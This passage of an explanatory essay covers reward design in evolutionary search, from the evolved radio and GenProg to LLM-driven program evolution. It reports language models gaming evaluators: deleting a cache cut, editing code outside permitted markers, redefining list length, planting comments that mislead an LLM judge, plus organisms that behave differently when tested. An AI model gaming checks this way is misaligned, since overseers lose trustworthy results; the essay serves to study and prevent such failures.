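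In each generation, the fitter half of the population produced mutated offspring that replaced the other half. Once half the controllers had won at least once, no controller without a win could reproduce, and the first mode no longer had any effect. Téllez and Angulo point out in *Progressive Design through Staged Evolution* (2008) that the early measure is still completely up to the designer. They also credit Stefano Nolfi with a similar approach in 1997, for a garbage-collecting robot.

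The resulting networks were large for their time, with at least 150 inputs from processed video and around 5,000 connections. To measure their absolute skill, the researchers had the best controller from each of four populations play 240 games against a controller they had programmed by hand. Two of the four won a modest majority of their games. The method had started from random networks and produced players about as good as a hand-made one, although again there was no comparison with a fitness function that counted only wins.

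### Cheap tests before costly ones

Filters can save computing time as well as guide a search. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, language models propose changes to a program and an evolutionary search decides which versions to build on. The user supplies the code that scores each version, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) identifies as the fitness function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that it is feasible to spend on the order of 100 hours of computing on scoring a single candidate.

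They therefore offer an *evaluation cascade*. The user arranges test cases in sets of increasing difficulty, and a candidate moves to the next set only if its results on all earlier sets are promising enough. Before these tests, a small-scale trial filters out faulty programs. Suppose that 1,000 candidates need ten hours each for a full test, and that a one-minute test can eliminate 900 of them. Testing every candidate in full would take 10,000 hours, while the cascade would take about 1,017.

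A filter like this can reject good candidates. An algorithm that is slow on small inputs and very fast on large ones would fail a small-scale speed test and never be tested on large inputs. The danger is the same as with the robot that drove backwards to the lamp. A designer can reduce it by setting the early thresholds low and using the early tests to look for outright failure.

Novikov and colleagues used the cascade to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Each candidate was a program that searched for a multiplication procedure. They ran it on several matrix sizes from several random starting points, and scored it on the smallest number of multiplications it found for each size and on the fraction of starting points that led to that number. The number of multiplications was the target, and the fraction served as an intermediate signal. For example, if two programs both find a procedure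 with 49 multiplications, but one does so on eight attempts out of ten and the other on three, the first gets a better score. One evolved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for this type of method, 49, had stood since 1969.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* now gives users more detailed advice on arranging such tests. A candidate passes through three gates. The first checks that the code is well formed and safe to run, and candidates that fail it receive a huge fixed penalty, such as minus a trillion. The second tests correctness, and the third measures performance, such as speed. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a search that follows the same principle and returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the population.

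Two Google Cloud pages seem to give conflicting advice about the second gate. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, because a plain fail would hide how close the program is to passing. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping correctness out of the reward and giving every incorrect program a failure score, however fast it is. It calls this the main defence against programs that game the metric.

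A weighted sum shows the reason for the stricter advice. Suppose a program's score is the fraction of tests it passes plus its speed relative to the original. A program that passes all five tests at the original speed scores $1 + 1 = 2$. If a mutation deletes the slow code that handles a difficult case, the program fails one test but runs twice as fast. It then scores $0.8 + 2 = 2.8$, so selection favors the broken version.

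An ordered score can satisfy both recommendations. If it ranks every correct program above every incorrect one and counts speed only among correct programs, it can safely rank the incorrect ones by the fraction of tests they pass. This partial credit helps the search before any program is correct, and deleting the difficult case no longer improves a program's score. The three gates do something close to this, since an incorrect program doesn't reach the speed test.

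No arrangement of gates can make up for a test that a wrong program can pass. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that candidates sometimes raise their score by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring code mishandles. An ordered score would consistently rank such a program first.

### Searches that stages did not improve

The Capture the Flag experiment also tested staged tasks. Two of the four populations trained from the start in the most difficult maze. The other two went through a series of seven mazes, starting with a very simple one and moving to a harder one whenever the population as a whole won enough games.

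Populations that started in the easier mazes produced winners sooner. The one that Nelson, Grant and colleagues describe in detail had won enough to leave the first maze by generation 25, whereas no controller in the difficult maze won both its games before generation 100. This advantage did not last. Two of the final controllers beat the hand-coded opponent, one from a population trained only in the difficult maze and the other from a population that had progressed through the easier ones.

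The researchers concluded that increasing the difficulty step by step had brought no clear advantage. They suggested that the first mode of their fitness function had already solved the problem the easy mazes would have solved, by getting the population past the point where nobody could win. This makes sense, but four populations are few to base it on. According to the contents of his 2003 dissertation, *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, Nelson also varied how the program chose opponents, so each combination of maze and method of choosing opponents had only one population. A moderate benefit from the easier mazes could easily have gone unnoticed.

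Anders Christensen and Marco Dorigo tested the question directly in *Incremental Evolution of Robot Controllers for a Highly Integrated Task* (2006). Their robots were physically connected and had to move as a group toward a light without falling into holes in the floor. The researchers tried dividing the behaviour into parts that the robots learned one after another, and also tried making the arena harder step by step. Neither strategy did better than evolving controllers for the complete task from the beginning.

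Christensen and Dorigo attributed this to how the parts of the task depend on each other. Connected robots can't avoid a hole one at a time, because each pulls on the rest, so avoiding holes, heading for the light and moving together are hardly separate skills. A group that has first learned to go straight to the light on a solid floor may have to give up much of that behaviour when holes appear. In Avida, by contrast, most of the instructions that EQU needed were already being used to perform simpler functions.

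Stages may still be useful for other robots. Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen had evolved prey-catching controllers by making the prey harder to catch in steps. But Téllez and Angulo, writing in 2008, knew of no successful use of incremental evolution on a robot with many sensors and motors to coordinate. They responded by using more of the designer's knowledge. They gave each sensor and motor its own small neural network, evolved a few of these networks on a simple task, and then froze them while evolving the next few on a harder one. Freezing prevents later mutations from undoing what the robot has already learned, but it also prevents later stages from correcting earlier mistakes.

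## How a stage reward leads to an unintended solution

Stages that bring no benefit, as with the connected robots, mostly waste computing time. A badly chosen stage reward can keep a search from reaching the target, because the population fills with unintended solutions. But these also appear in searches without stage rewards, so a designer who finds one has to work out what caused it before changing the score.

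### Three sources

An unintended solution can come from a stage reward, from the final measure, or from a fault in the simulator or test.

A stage reward led the lamp robot to turn to face the lamp and then stay put. Similarly, a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for riding toward a goal learned to ride in circles.

Karl Sims's falling creatures came from the final measure, average speed over ten seconds. (Some of Peter Krčah's virtual creatures, which he scored on jumping height, were simply tall.)

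When a test is faulty, the measure itself may be fine, but a candidate relies on something that exists only in the test. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes an example from attempts to evolve a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low, and vice versa. Layzell applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order. The score was the total output voltage for the low inputs minus the total for the high ones, which directly measures what a NOT gate does. After about 2,000 generations, the search produced a nearly perfect gate that had no connection to the 0-volt line, which it should have needed to work. The current was returning through the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged it.

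Two checks help distinguish these sources. The first is to remove the stage points and score the candidate again. Under the heavier weighted sum for the lamp robot, the robot that turns and stays drops from 100 points to 0. If the score holds up, the designer can try the second check, which is to keep the measure and change the conditions. Sims's creatures would presumably fall just as fast on another patch of simulated ground, whereas Layzell's gate fails once the oscilloscope is removed. Both checks show what keeps a candidate at the top of the ranking, but something else may have brought it there, as happened with the evolved radio.

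### The argument, premise by premise

A stage reward leads a search to an unintended solution if four things are true:

1. Some candidates earn the intermediate signal without reaching the target.
2. The search can reach these candidates more easily than it can reach the target.
3. The rest of the scoring does not rank candidates that are closer to the target above them.
4. Selection spreads them before the search finds anything better.

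The population then consists of candidates that produce the signal but do nothing else useful. New candidates are small variations on these, so the search mostly explores better ways to produce the signal.

A stage reward is harmless if candidates can earn it only by reaching the target. The bit-string search that awards a point for each correct bit nearly meets this condition, since every point brings the string closer to the target.

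Sometimes the target is as easy to reach as the intermediate step. If the lamp is only ten centimetres away, the designer hardly needs a reward for facing it. The way a program encodes its candidates can also affect how easily the search reaches the target. When Layzell changed how a string of bits described his circuits and allowed ten transistors instead of two, a working NOT gate appeared after about 200 generations instead of 2,000.

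If the scoring does separate the candidates, the unintended solution only causes a delay. In Layzell's experiment, a circuit with a constant output was useless as a NOT gate but scored zero, the midpoint of a scale from −140,000 to 140,000. The population stayed near that score for about 2,000 generations. Once it contained a circuit that reliably scored above zero, it took only about 50 more generations to get close to the maximum. The delay can be very long, though, if a population has settled on the wrong candidates.

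Finally, selection may be too weak to spread the candidates that earn the stage reward, or the program may be designed to keep its population varied. Other designs then survive longer, and one of them may lead to the target. Simply weakening selection is a poor remedy, because a stage reward can't guide the search if it doesn't affect which candidates survive.

### How quickly they spread

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has found the easy way to earn the signal, and that it and its descendants leave twice as many offspring as the others. If $p_n$ is their share of the population after $n$ generations, the ratio of their share to everyone else's doubles each time:

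$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 2^n \cdot \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The ratio of individuals with the unintended solution to those without it starts at 1 to 999. After five generations it is 32 to 999, so individuals with the unintended solution make up about 3% of the population and a designer could easily overlook them. After ten generations the ratio is 1,024 to 999, and they make up just over half. After fifteen, they make up 97%.

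Leaving twice as many offspring is a fairly common advantage. In the Capture the Flag experiment, for example, the number of copies of a top-scoring controller doubled each generation, apart from any that mutation spoiled. With an advantage of only 10%, the candidates would need about 73 generations to make up half the population.

A single candidate can also die out by bad luck. If the number of its offspring varies at random around an average of two, its line disappears about one time in five. Many programs prevent this by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, a rule called *elitism*. This protects good designs and unintended solutions equally well.

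Giving the target a far higher score than the step often doesn't help, because a takeover can be complete within 20 generations, while even a circuit as simple as Layzell's first NOT gate took 2,000.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that covers the first premise. They compare a true reward function with a *proxy*, the substitute that the search actually maximises. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ under one of them and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under the other. The pair is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

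$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if a search could switch from one policy to another and gain proxy reward while losing true reward. The heavier weighted sum for the lamp robot is hackable because it ranks the robot that turns and stays put above the one that drives backwards to the lamp.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic outranks one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, provided that the robot's policy fixes which rooms it cleans.

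The proviso matters because a proxy that leaves out only one room can still give the worse robot a higher score. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, it is worth 1.5 points to the owner but earns 0.5 from the proxy, which doesn't count the kitchen. Another robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, so it is worth 1 point and earns 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this always happens if the set includes every random policy. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. This is because a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Two reward functions with really different weights differ on whether some small trade, in which the robot does a little more of one thing and a little less of another,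 is an improvement. Random policies make every such trade possible. Averaging over several games had a similar effect on Darwin United's ordered score.

The theorem therefore applies to almost any stage reward in reinforcement learning. Unless the added reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, the new total is hackable over the set of all random policies. The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that a search is likely to find it, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition even counts pairs in which no search would find the better policy; their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

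The theorem also doesn't extend to finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor rates every policy the same. The ordered score for the lamp robot, $T + 0.9f$, is such a proxy as long as each robot has one fixed arrival time in whole seconds. But a population selected by that score can still fill up with robots that turn and stay. Whether a score is hackable doesn't determine whether the search reaches the target, because the definition doesn't cover how easily the search reaches each candidate or how fast selection spreads it.

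In a later definition, only the best policy matters. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic problem, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward. They call the proxy hackable if the policy that is best under it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the 2022 definition.

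This definition of hackability is arguably too lenient for stage rewards. The best possible robot under the heavier weighted sum faces the lamp and drives straight to it, so the score would not count as hackable with a random controller as the base policy, even though the search may never find that robot.

### Ten transistors and a target of 25 kilohertz

The evolved radio is a good test of the argument because its makers published the scoring rule, described what happened without the stage reward, and examined the circuits afterwards. Bird and Layzell describe the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Layzell ran it on an "evolvable motherboard" he had designed, which had about 1,500 electronic switches. A PC could set these in less than a millisecond to connect plug-in components in any combination. Every candidate was therefore a real circuit, and the program scored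 it on its measured output.

Layzell plugged in ten transistors and set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal by itself. The target frequency was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the frequency of such a circuit with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without any.

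In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (signal size) of oscillation. These runs failed because transistors oscillate only if the voltages and currents around them are set precisely, and a random circuit is extremely unlikely to have the right settings. He got past this bootstrap problem by rewarding the amplitude of any output, "even if the signal was just noise".

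The new fitness function was

$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz} \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the output amplitude and $f$ the frequency, each averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The term in brackets is greatest when $f$ equals the target of 25 kHz and falls by one hertz for every hertz of error in either direction. The fraction is the lowest of the 20 frequency readings divided by the highest, so it is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and close to 0 for an erratic one. A converter turned frequency into voltage, giving 3 volts at 25 kHz, so $k$ is 0.12 volts per kilohertz. The frequency part of the score is therefore worth at most 3.

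This is a weighted sum, with amplitude as the intermediate signal. The converter also created a threshold, because it registered a frequency only if the signal was larger than 10 millivolts. Below that, only amplitude distinguished one circuit's score from another's.

Layzell also anticipated interference from Britain's mains electricity, which hums at 50 Hz, so he gave no frequency points for anything at or below 60 Hz. But a circuit that picked up the hum still kept its points for amplitude.

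### Oscillators and receivers

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1% of 25 kHz and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators to reach their target frequency in a search that tested every candidate in hardware.

Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their signals measured only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The 20 samples covered just 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the received signals were steady enough over that short time to score well.

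A receiver needs an aerial, and the receiver must draw very little current so that it doesn't drain the faint signal. The long copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms kept the current small. The researchers confirmed the circuits' sensitivity by moving a hand toward the board. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose as the hand came close, stayed up while it was there, and fell when the person was earthed.

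Bird and Layzell don't publish scores for individual circuits, so the readings in this table are invented, but the amplitudes fit the ranges they report. The score assumes that amplitude is in volts.

| Circuit | Amplitude $a$ | Average frequency $f$ | $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| Noise amplifier | 0.04 V | 15 kHz | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Oscillator at the wrong frequency | 0.10 V | 5 kHz | 0.99 | 0.69 |
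| Receiver, measured for 2 milliseconds | 0.03 V | 24 kHz | 0.90 | 2.62 |
| Same receiver, measured for one second | 0.03 V | 15 kHz | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Oscillator at the target frequency | 0.10 V | 25 kHz | 0.99 | 3.07 |

A working oscillator scores higher than the receiver, but until the search finds one, the receiver easily scores highest. It even outscores a real oscillator that runs at the wrong frequency, though a designer would probably consider that oscillator much closer to the target. In that case, selection discards a circuit that generates its own signal and keeps one that picks up a signal from a computer.

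### The amplitude reward and the short window

The receiver ranks high because of the frequency part of the score, which was supposed to measure the target. In the table, amplitude contributes 0.03 of the receiver's 2.62 points, about 1%. A noise amplifier with the readings in the table would need an amplitude of more than 2.4 volts to match the receiver's score. The usual short account, that circuits rewarded for any output became radios, is therefore only partly right.

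Earlier, while no circuit produced 10 millivolts, selection could act only on the amplitude reward, which favoured circuits that amplified whatever signal they had. An amplifier is a sensible step toward an oscillator, which is an amplifier that feeds part of its output back into its input. But if the input is connected to a long copper track instead, the same amplifier picks up signals from the nearest computer. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that this took "probably one sudden key mutation". If he was right, a population of amplifiers was very close to producing a receiver and may have been much further from producing an oscillator.

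So the population contained amplifiers because of the reward, and receivers could rank so high because the window was short. Bird and Layzell mention both causes but did not repeat the experiment with a longer window, the obvious way to separate them.

Layzell's preliminary runs showed that removing one of the two causes, the amplitude reward, would probably have left no oscillators at all. Removing the other by lengthening the measurement window looks much less harmful. With a one-second window, the receiver in the table drops to 0.21 points, below even the oscillator at the wrong frequency, while oscillators that keep running steadily lose no points.

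Testing a circuit took about 8 milliseconds, including the time to set the switches, 5 milliseconds for the circuit to settle and 2 to measure it. Measuring every circuit for a second would make the search more than 100 times slower. But the program could retest only the best circuit of each generation for a second and lower its score if its signal wavered. With a population of 50, the size Layzell had used for his NOT gates, each generation would then take about 1.4 seconds instead of 0.4.

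A longer window would not have excluded every receiver, because a circuit that picked up a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal from a nearby device would have passed a test of any length. To rule out such a circuit, Layzell would have had to shield the board or check the circuits away from nearby equipment.

The successful runs also limit what can be predicted from the four premises. All 20 runs used the same stage reward and the same short window, and half of them reached the target. Bird and Layzell do not report how many of the other ten ended with receivers, or whether any of the successful populations evolved a receiver before reaching the target. The premises describe a risk, and chance seems to have played a large part in which runs ended with an unintended solution.

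### Other effects in the same laboratory

Layzell's circuits used their surroundings in several other ways, and the amplitude reward can't explain most of them. The NOT gate that ran through the oscilloscope, for example, had no stage reward. This behavior wasn't limited to his equipment, since Thompson (1997) had earlier evolved a circuit that used unplanned physical effects to help distinguish two tones.

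Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. If the program set up the same circuit again, the circuit ran whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the switches closed in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as an electric charge, that only the original order produced.

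The researchers also replaced the transistors in the evolved oscillators with others of nominally the same type, and the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A 25 kHz oscillator could thus drop to 17.5 kHz. Layzell had left out capacitors because they are hard to build into chips, but a chip design also has to work with whatever transistors the factory produces. The ten successes met the target as he had measured it, on one board with one set of parts, but they would have failed as designs for manufacture.

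The problem here was the test, because every candidate was scored on the same hardware in the same room. Changing the stage reward would not have helped. In his 1998 report, Layzell discusses how Thompson was trying to fix this by evaluating each circuit on several devices at different temperatures. Layzell wondered whether this would rule out too many of the useful physical effects that evolution might find.

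### A failure or a new kind of sensor

Journalists tended to describe this as cheating. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that "hacked the system by becoming a radio". Layzell told the magazine he had reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", much as people do when a child solves a common problem in an original way.

The researchers considered the radio the more important result. Their paper is about how new senses evolve, and they mention the ten working oscillators mainly as background. In nature, new sensors often develop from parts that used to do something else. Two of the small bones in the mammalian ear were once part of the jaw. Bird and Layzell argue that the radio came about similarly, from switches and copper tracks that nobody had intended as an aerial. They knew of only one earlier device like it, an "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask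 grew from metal threads in a chemical solution in 1958. Pask rewarded the threads with more current, and in about half a day they could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues make the same case for artists. The journal's editors accidentally changed one sentence to credit the authors, instead of the circuits, with achieving the aerial and the high input resistance. They had to print a correction because the paper's central claim was that no person had designed the sensor.

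On this view the radio is still an unintended solution, since the term depends on what the designer wanted and Layzell wanted an oscillator. The view also shows what a designer may lose by closing every loophole. Bird and colleagues accept that tighter constraints would make evolved circuits more robust, but think the constraints would also prevent the circuits from developing new sensors. A simulation, for instance, contains only the influences its programmer thought of, so no circuit evolved in one could have made use of the PCs. Simulation might not have produced the oscillators either, because the evolved oscillators failed to oscillate when the researchers simulated them, even with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits.

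## What other evolutionary experiments show

The evolved radio resulted from a stage reward and a measurement window that was too short. Many other well-known exploits in evolutionary search (unintended solutions that depend on a loophole in the scoring) arose without a stage reward. In those cases, either the final measure left out part of what the designer wanted, or the test differed from the conditions that mattered.

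### Creatures that did not jump

Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krčah tried to evolve virtual creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that never moved.

Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower gains nothing, because its lowest block stays where it is. Some of the new creatures were very tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they were not jumping either. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which left the foot high in the air.

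The two measures were

$$F_1 = \max_t c(t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_2 = \max_t h(t)$$

where $c(t)$ is the height of the centre of gravity at time $t$ and $h(t)$ is the height of the block that started lowest. Both reward length. A tower twice as tall scores about twice as much on $F_1$, and a pole twice as long can swing its foot about twice as high. Subtracting the starting height of the centre of gravity from $F_1$ would deal with both exploits, since the tower's centre of gravity stays still and the pole's mostly falls. But then a creature could score by starting flat on the ground and standing up. A designer would have to count only the height gained after the whole body has left the ground.

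Even that would not have stopped some of Karl Sims's creatures, which struck two of their own corners together and triggered a simulator error that threw them into the air. Krčah's simulator had no such fault in these cases and measured both heights correctly. He also gave no stage rewards, so the problem was the final measure.

### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. It scores each candidate by how many tests it passes, which is a form of partial credit. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

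The tests checked that the output was in order, but not that it contained the same numbers as the original list, so an empty list passed. Partial credit did not cause the problem, since the empty list would have earned points even if only programs that passed every test had scored.

In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing. The measure was reasonable here, and the flaw was that candidates could tamper with the test. Candidates that had deleted nothing also got perfect scores, so a researcher could have read a top-ranked program's code without finding the cause.

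A third project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost none. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to keep copying speed from improving so he could study robustness to mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

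Copying speeds stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, which let them pass the test meant to remove them, and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability $p$ on each occasion. It survives the test if it happens not to perform the task there, and it benefits later if it does perform it. The chance of both is

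$$p(1-p)$$

which is greatest when $p$ is one half, at 25%. Testing every mutant $n$ times reduces the chance to $p(1-p)^n$ but not to zero. With ten tests, a mutant that performs the task one time in eleven still gets through and benefits about 3.5% of the time. That is plenty for a population that produces thousands of mutants.

Ofria's final fix tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Copying speed had been the right thing to measure, but the test was flawed, first because its inputs were recognisably different and then because one trial is weak evidence of how an organism that behaves at random will usually perform.

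### What 32 anecdotes can prove

Several other cases in the collection are just as easy to classify.

| What the designer wanted | What evolution produced | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that learn which items are food and which are poison | Networks that ignored the items and switched between eating and not eating, because food and poison always alternated | Test |
| A brake controller that stops landing aircraft with little mechanical stress | A force so large that the stored number overflowed to zero, which counted as no stress | Simulator |
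| Better lens systems for optical instruments | A system twice as good as earlier ones on paper, with one lens over 20 metres thick | Final measure |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space | Simulator |

(In the carbon case, the physicists corrected their energy model, the next run broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.)

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. These show that exploits happen to experienced researchers in many kinds of system, and Krčah's creatures show that a corrected measure can fail too. They don't establish how often any of this happens, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The 90 submissions might come from a thousand experiments or a hundred thousand. Some of the 32 are results that were better than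 expected or that resembled something in nature, rather than exploits. Lehman and colleagues write that selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, but this estimates its share of the surprises and can't be used to work out how often it happens across all experiments.

The collection probably also over-represents exploits that are easy to notice. Krčah's poles scored nearly ten times better than his real jumpers, GenProg's perfect programs appeared all at once, and evolution solved the aircraft brake problem almost immediately when it should have taken many generations. An exploit that improved a score by 3% would not stand out like this, and some may have gone into published results unnoticed.

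*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with the same limits, presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented.

### When a language model writes the variations

A random mutation can delete a check in a program but will hardly ever write a working replacement, whereas the language models in AlphaEvolve and similar systems can write one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* quotes a mathematician who said that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". If a score depends on the length of a list, a program that redefines length in this way can report whatever length scores best.

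The mathematician was one of 11 who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The study describes reward hacking (exploiting the score) as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. This is better evidence of how often it happens than a collection of striking stories, because it comes from ordinary use, but it is an impression rather than a rate.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports the same problem and gives one cause in particular. Some mathematical problems ask for a function that is never negative. A computer can't test every point, so the evaluator may test only a grid of them. Suppose the grid points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

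$$f(x) = -\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

is exactly zero at every grid point and passes, yet it is negative everywhere else and falls to −1 halfway between them. The fault is in the test, and a designer who knows something about the function can repair it. If the function's slope is never steeper than $L$ and the grid points are a distance $d$ apart, no point is more than $d/2$ from the grid, so the function can't drop more than $Ld/2$ below the nearest tested value. Requiring at least $Ld/2$ at each grid point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative in between.

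### A compression rule that kept everything

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent case. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the key-value (KV) cache. To save space, an eviction policy discards the results for tokens that seem unimportant. The researchers evolved these policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each policy scored the tokens and returned a list of the ones to keep.

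The researchers measured how well the language model performed on long-text tasks with a policy that was supposed to discard 88% of the cache. In two of four runs, the best policy scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its entire cache. This was suspiciously good, so the researchers checked which tokens those policies had kept and found that they had discarded none.

The original code rearranged the list of tokens so that the $k$ best came last, then cut the list down to its last $k$ entries. The language model had deleted the five characters that made the cut. The policy now returned every token in a different order, and the surrounding program kept them all. The evaluator did not check the number of tokens kept against the number allowed.

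With the cut restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best of the hand-designed policies in the same test scored 70.6, and the researchers' own best policy, from a separate series of runs, scored 84.6. The exploit had hidden the 41-point gap between the two policies, because a policy that keeps every token gets the same score however badly it ranks them. Selection could no longer improve the ranking, since the exploit had made the score flat at the top of the scale, much as the bootstrap problem makes it flat at the bottom.

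The same thing happened again in a longer run, this time in code that the search was not supposed to change. The researchers had put the function that selects tokens outside the markers showing which part of the file to evolve. At step 1,073, with 83% of the cache to be discarded, the best program scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' best policy. At step 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it as the best. The language model had edited the token-selection function so that it no longer cut the cache. OpenEvolve's standard prompt never mentioned the markers, and OpenEvolve accepted edits anywhere in the file. The search later discarded the good program from step 1,073.

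The researchers used staged scoring throughout, with an evaluation cascade that tested policies on a small part of the benchmark and then on a larger one. But the policies that kept everything scored about 95 or 96 on both parts, so removing the points for the first part would not have lowered their rank. The fault was in the final measure, which covered only accuracy, although the researchers wanted accuracy within a memory limit.

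### Idle experts and missing data

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps when they used program search on ten problems in computer systems. One problem involved language models made of many sub-networks, called experts, spread over several processors. Each token needs only some of the experts, and some experts are much busier than others. The program had to copy the busy experts and distribute the copies so that every processor had about the same amount of work.

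Half of the score measured balance, which is the average processor load divided by the highest load, and the other half rewarded a fast balancing program. Four processors with loads of 100, 60, 30 and 10 have an average load of 50, so their balance is 50/100, or 0.5, where 1 is perfect. One evolved program achieved a high balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. This made the remaining work easy to spread evenly, but a model without most of its experts is useless. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert.

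In another problem, the program had to find the cheapest way to send data between cloud providers. One candidate left out part of the data and cut the cost by 90%. A third problem involved placing models on processors with limited memory. One candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit and included code to catch the resulting error and carry on.

All three are faults in the final measure and resemble the compression case. The designers scored something to minimize or maximize and took for granted a condition that any human engineer would have respected.

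### Judges that can be misled

An evaluator may contain a language model, which the search can also exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes puzzles and solutions, and another labels each puzzle with the skills it requires, chosen from a list of ten. The aim is to fill an archive with a puzzle for every combination of skills.

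In a test that began with only three puzzles, the archive filled quickly, but mostly with simple and irrelevant code. The first model had started putting a comment listing difficult skills at the top of its code, and the second model copied that list into its label without checking the code. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by removing the comments before showing the code to the second model.

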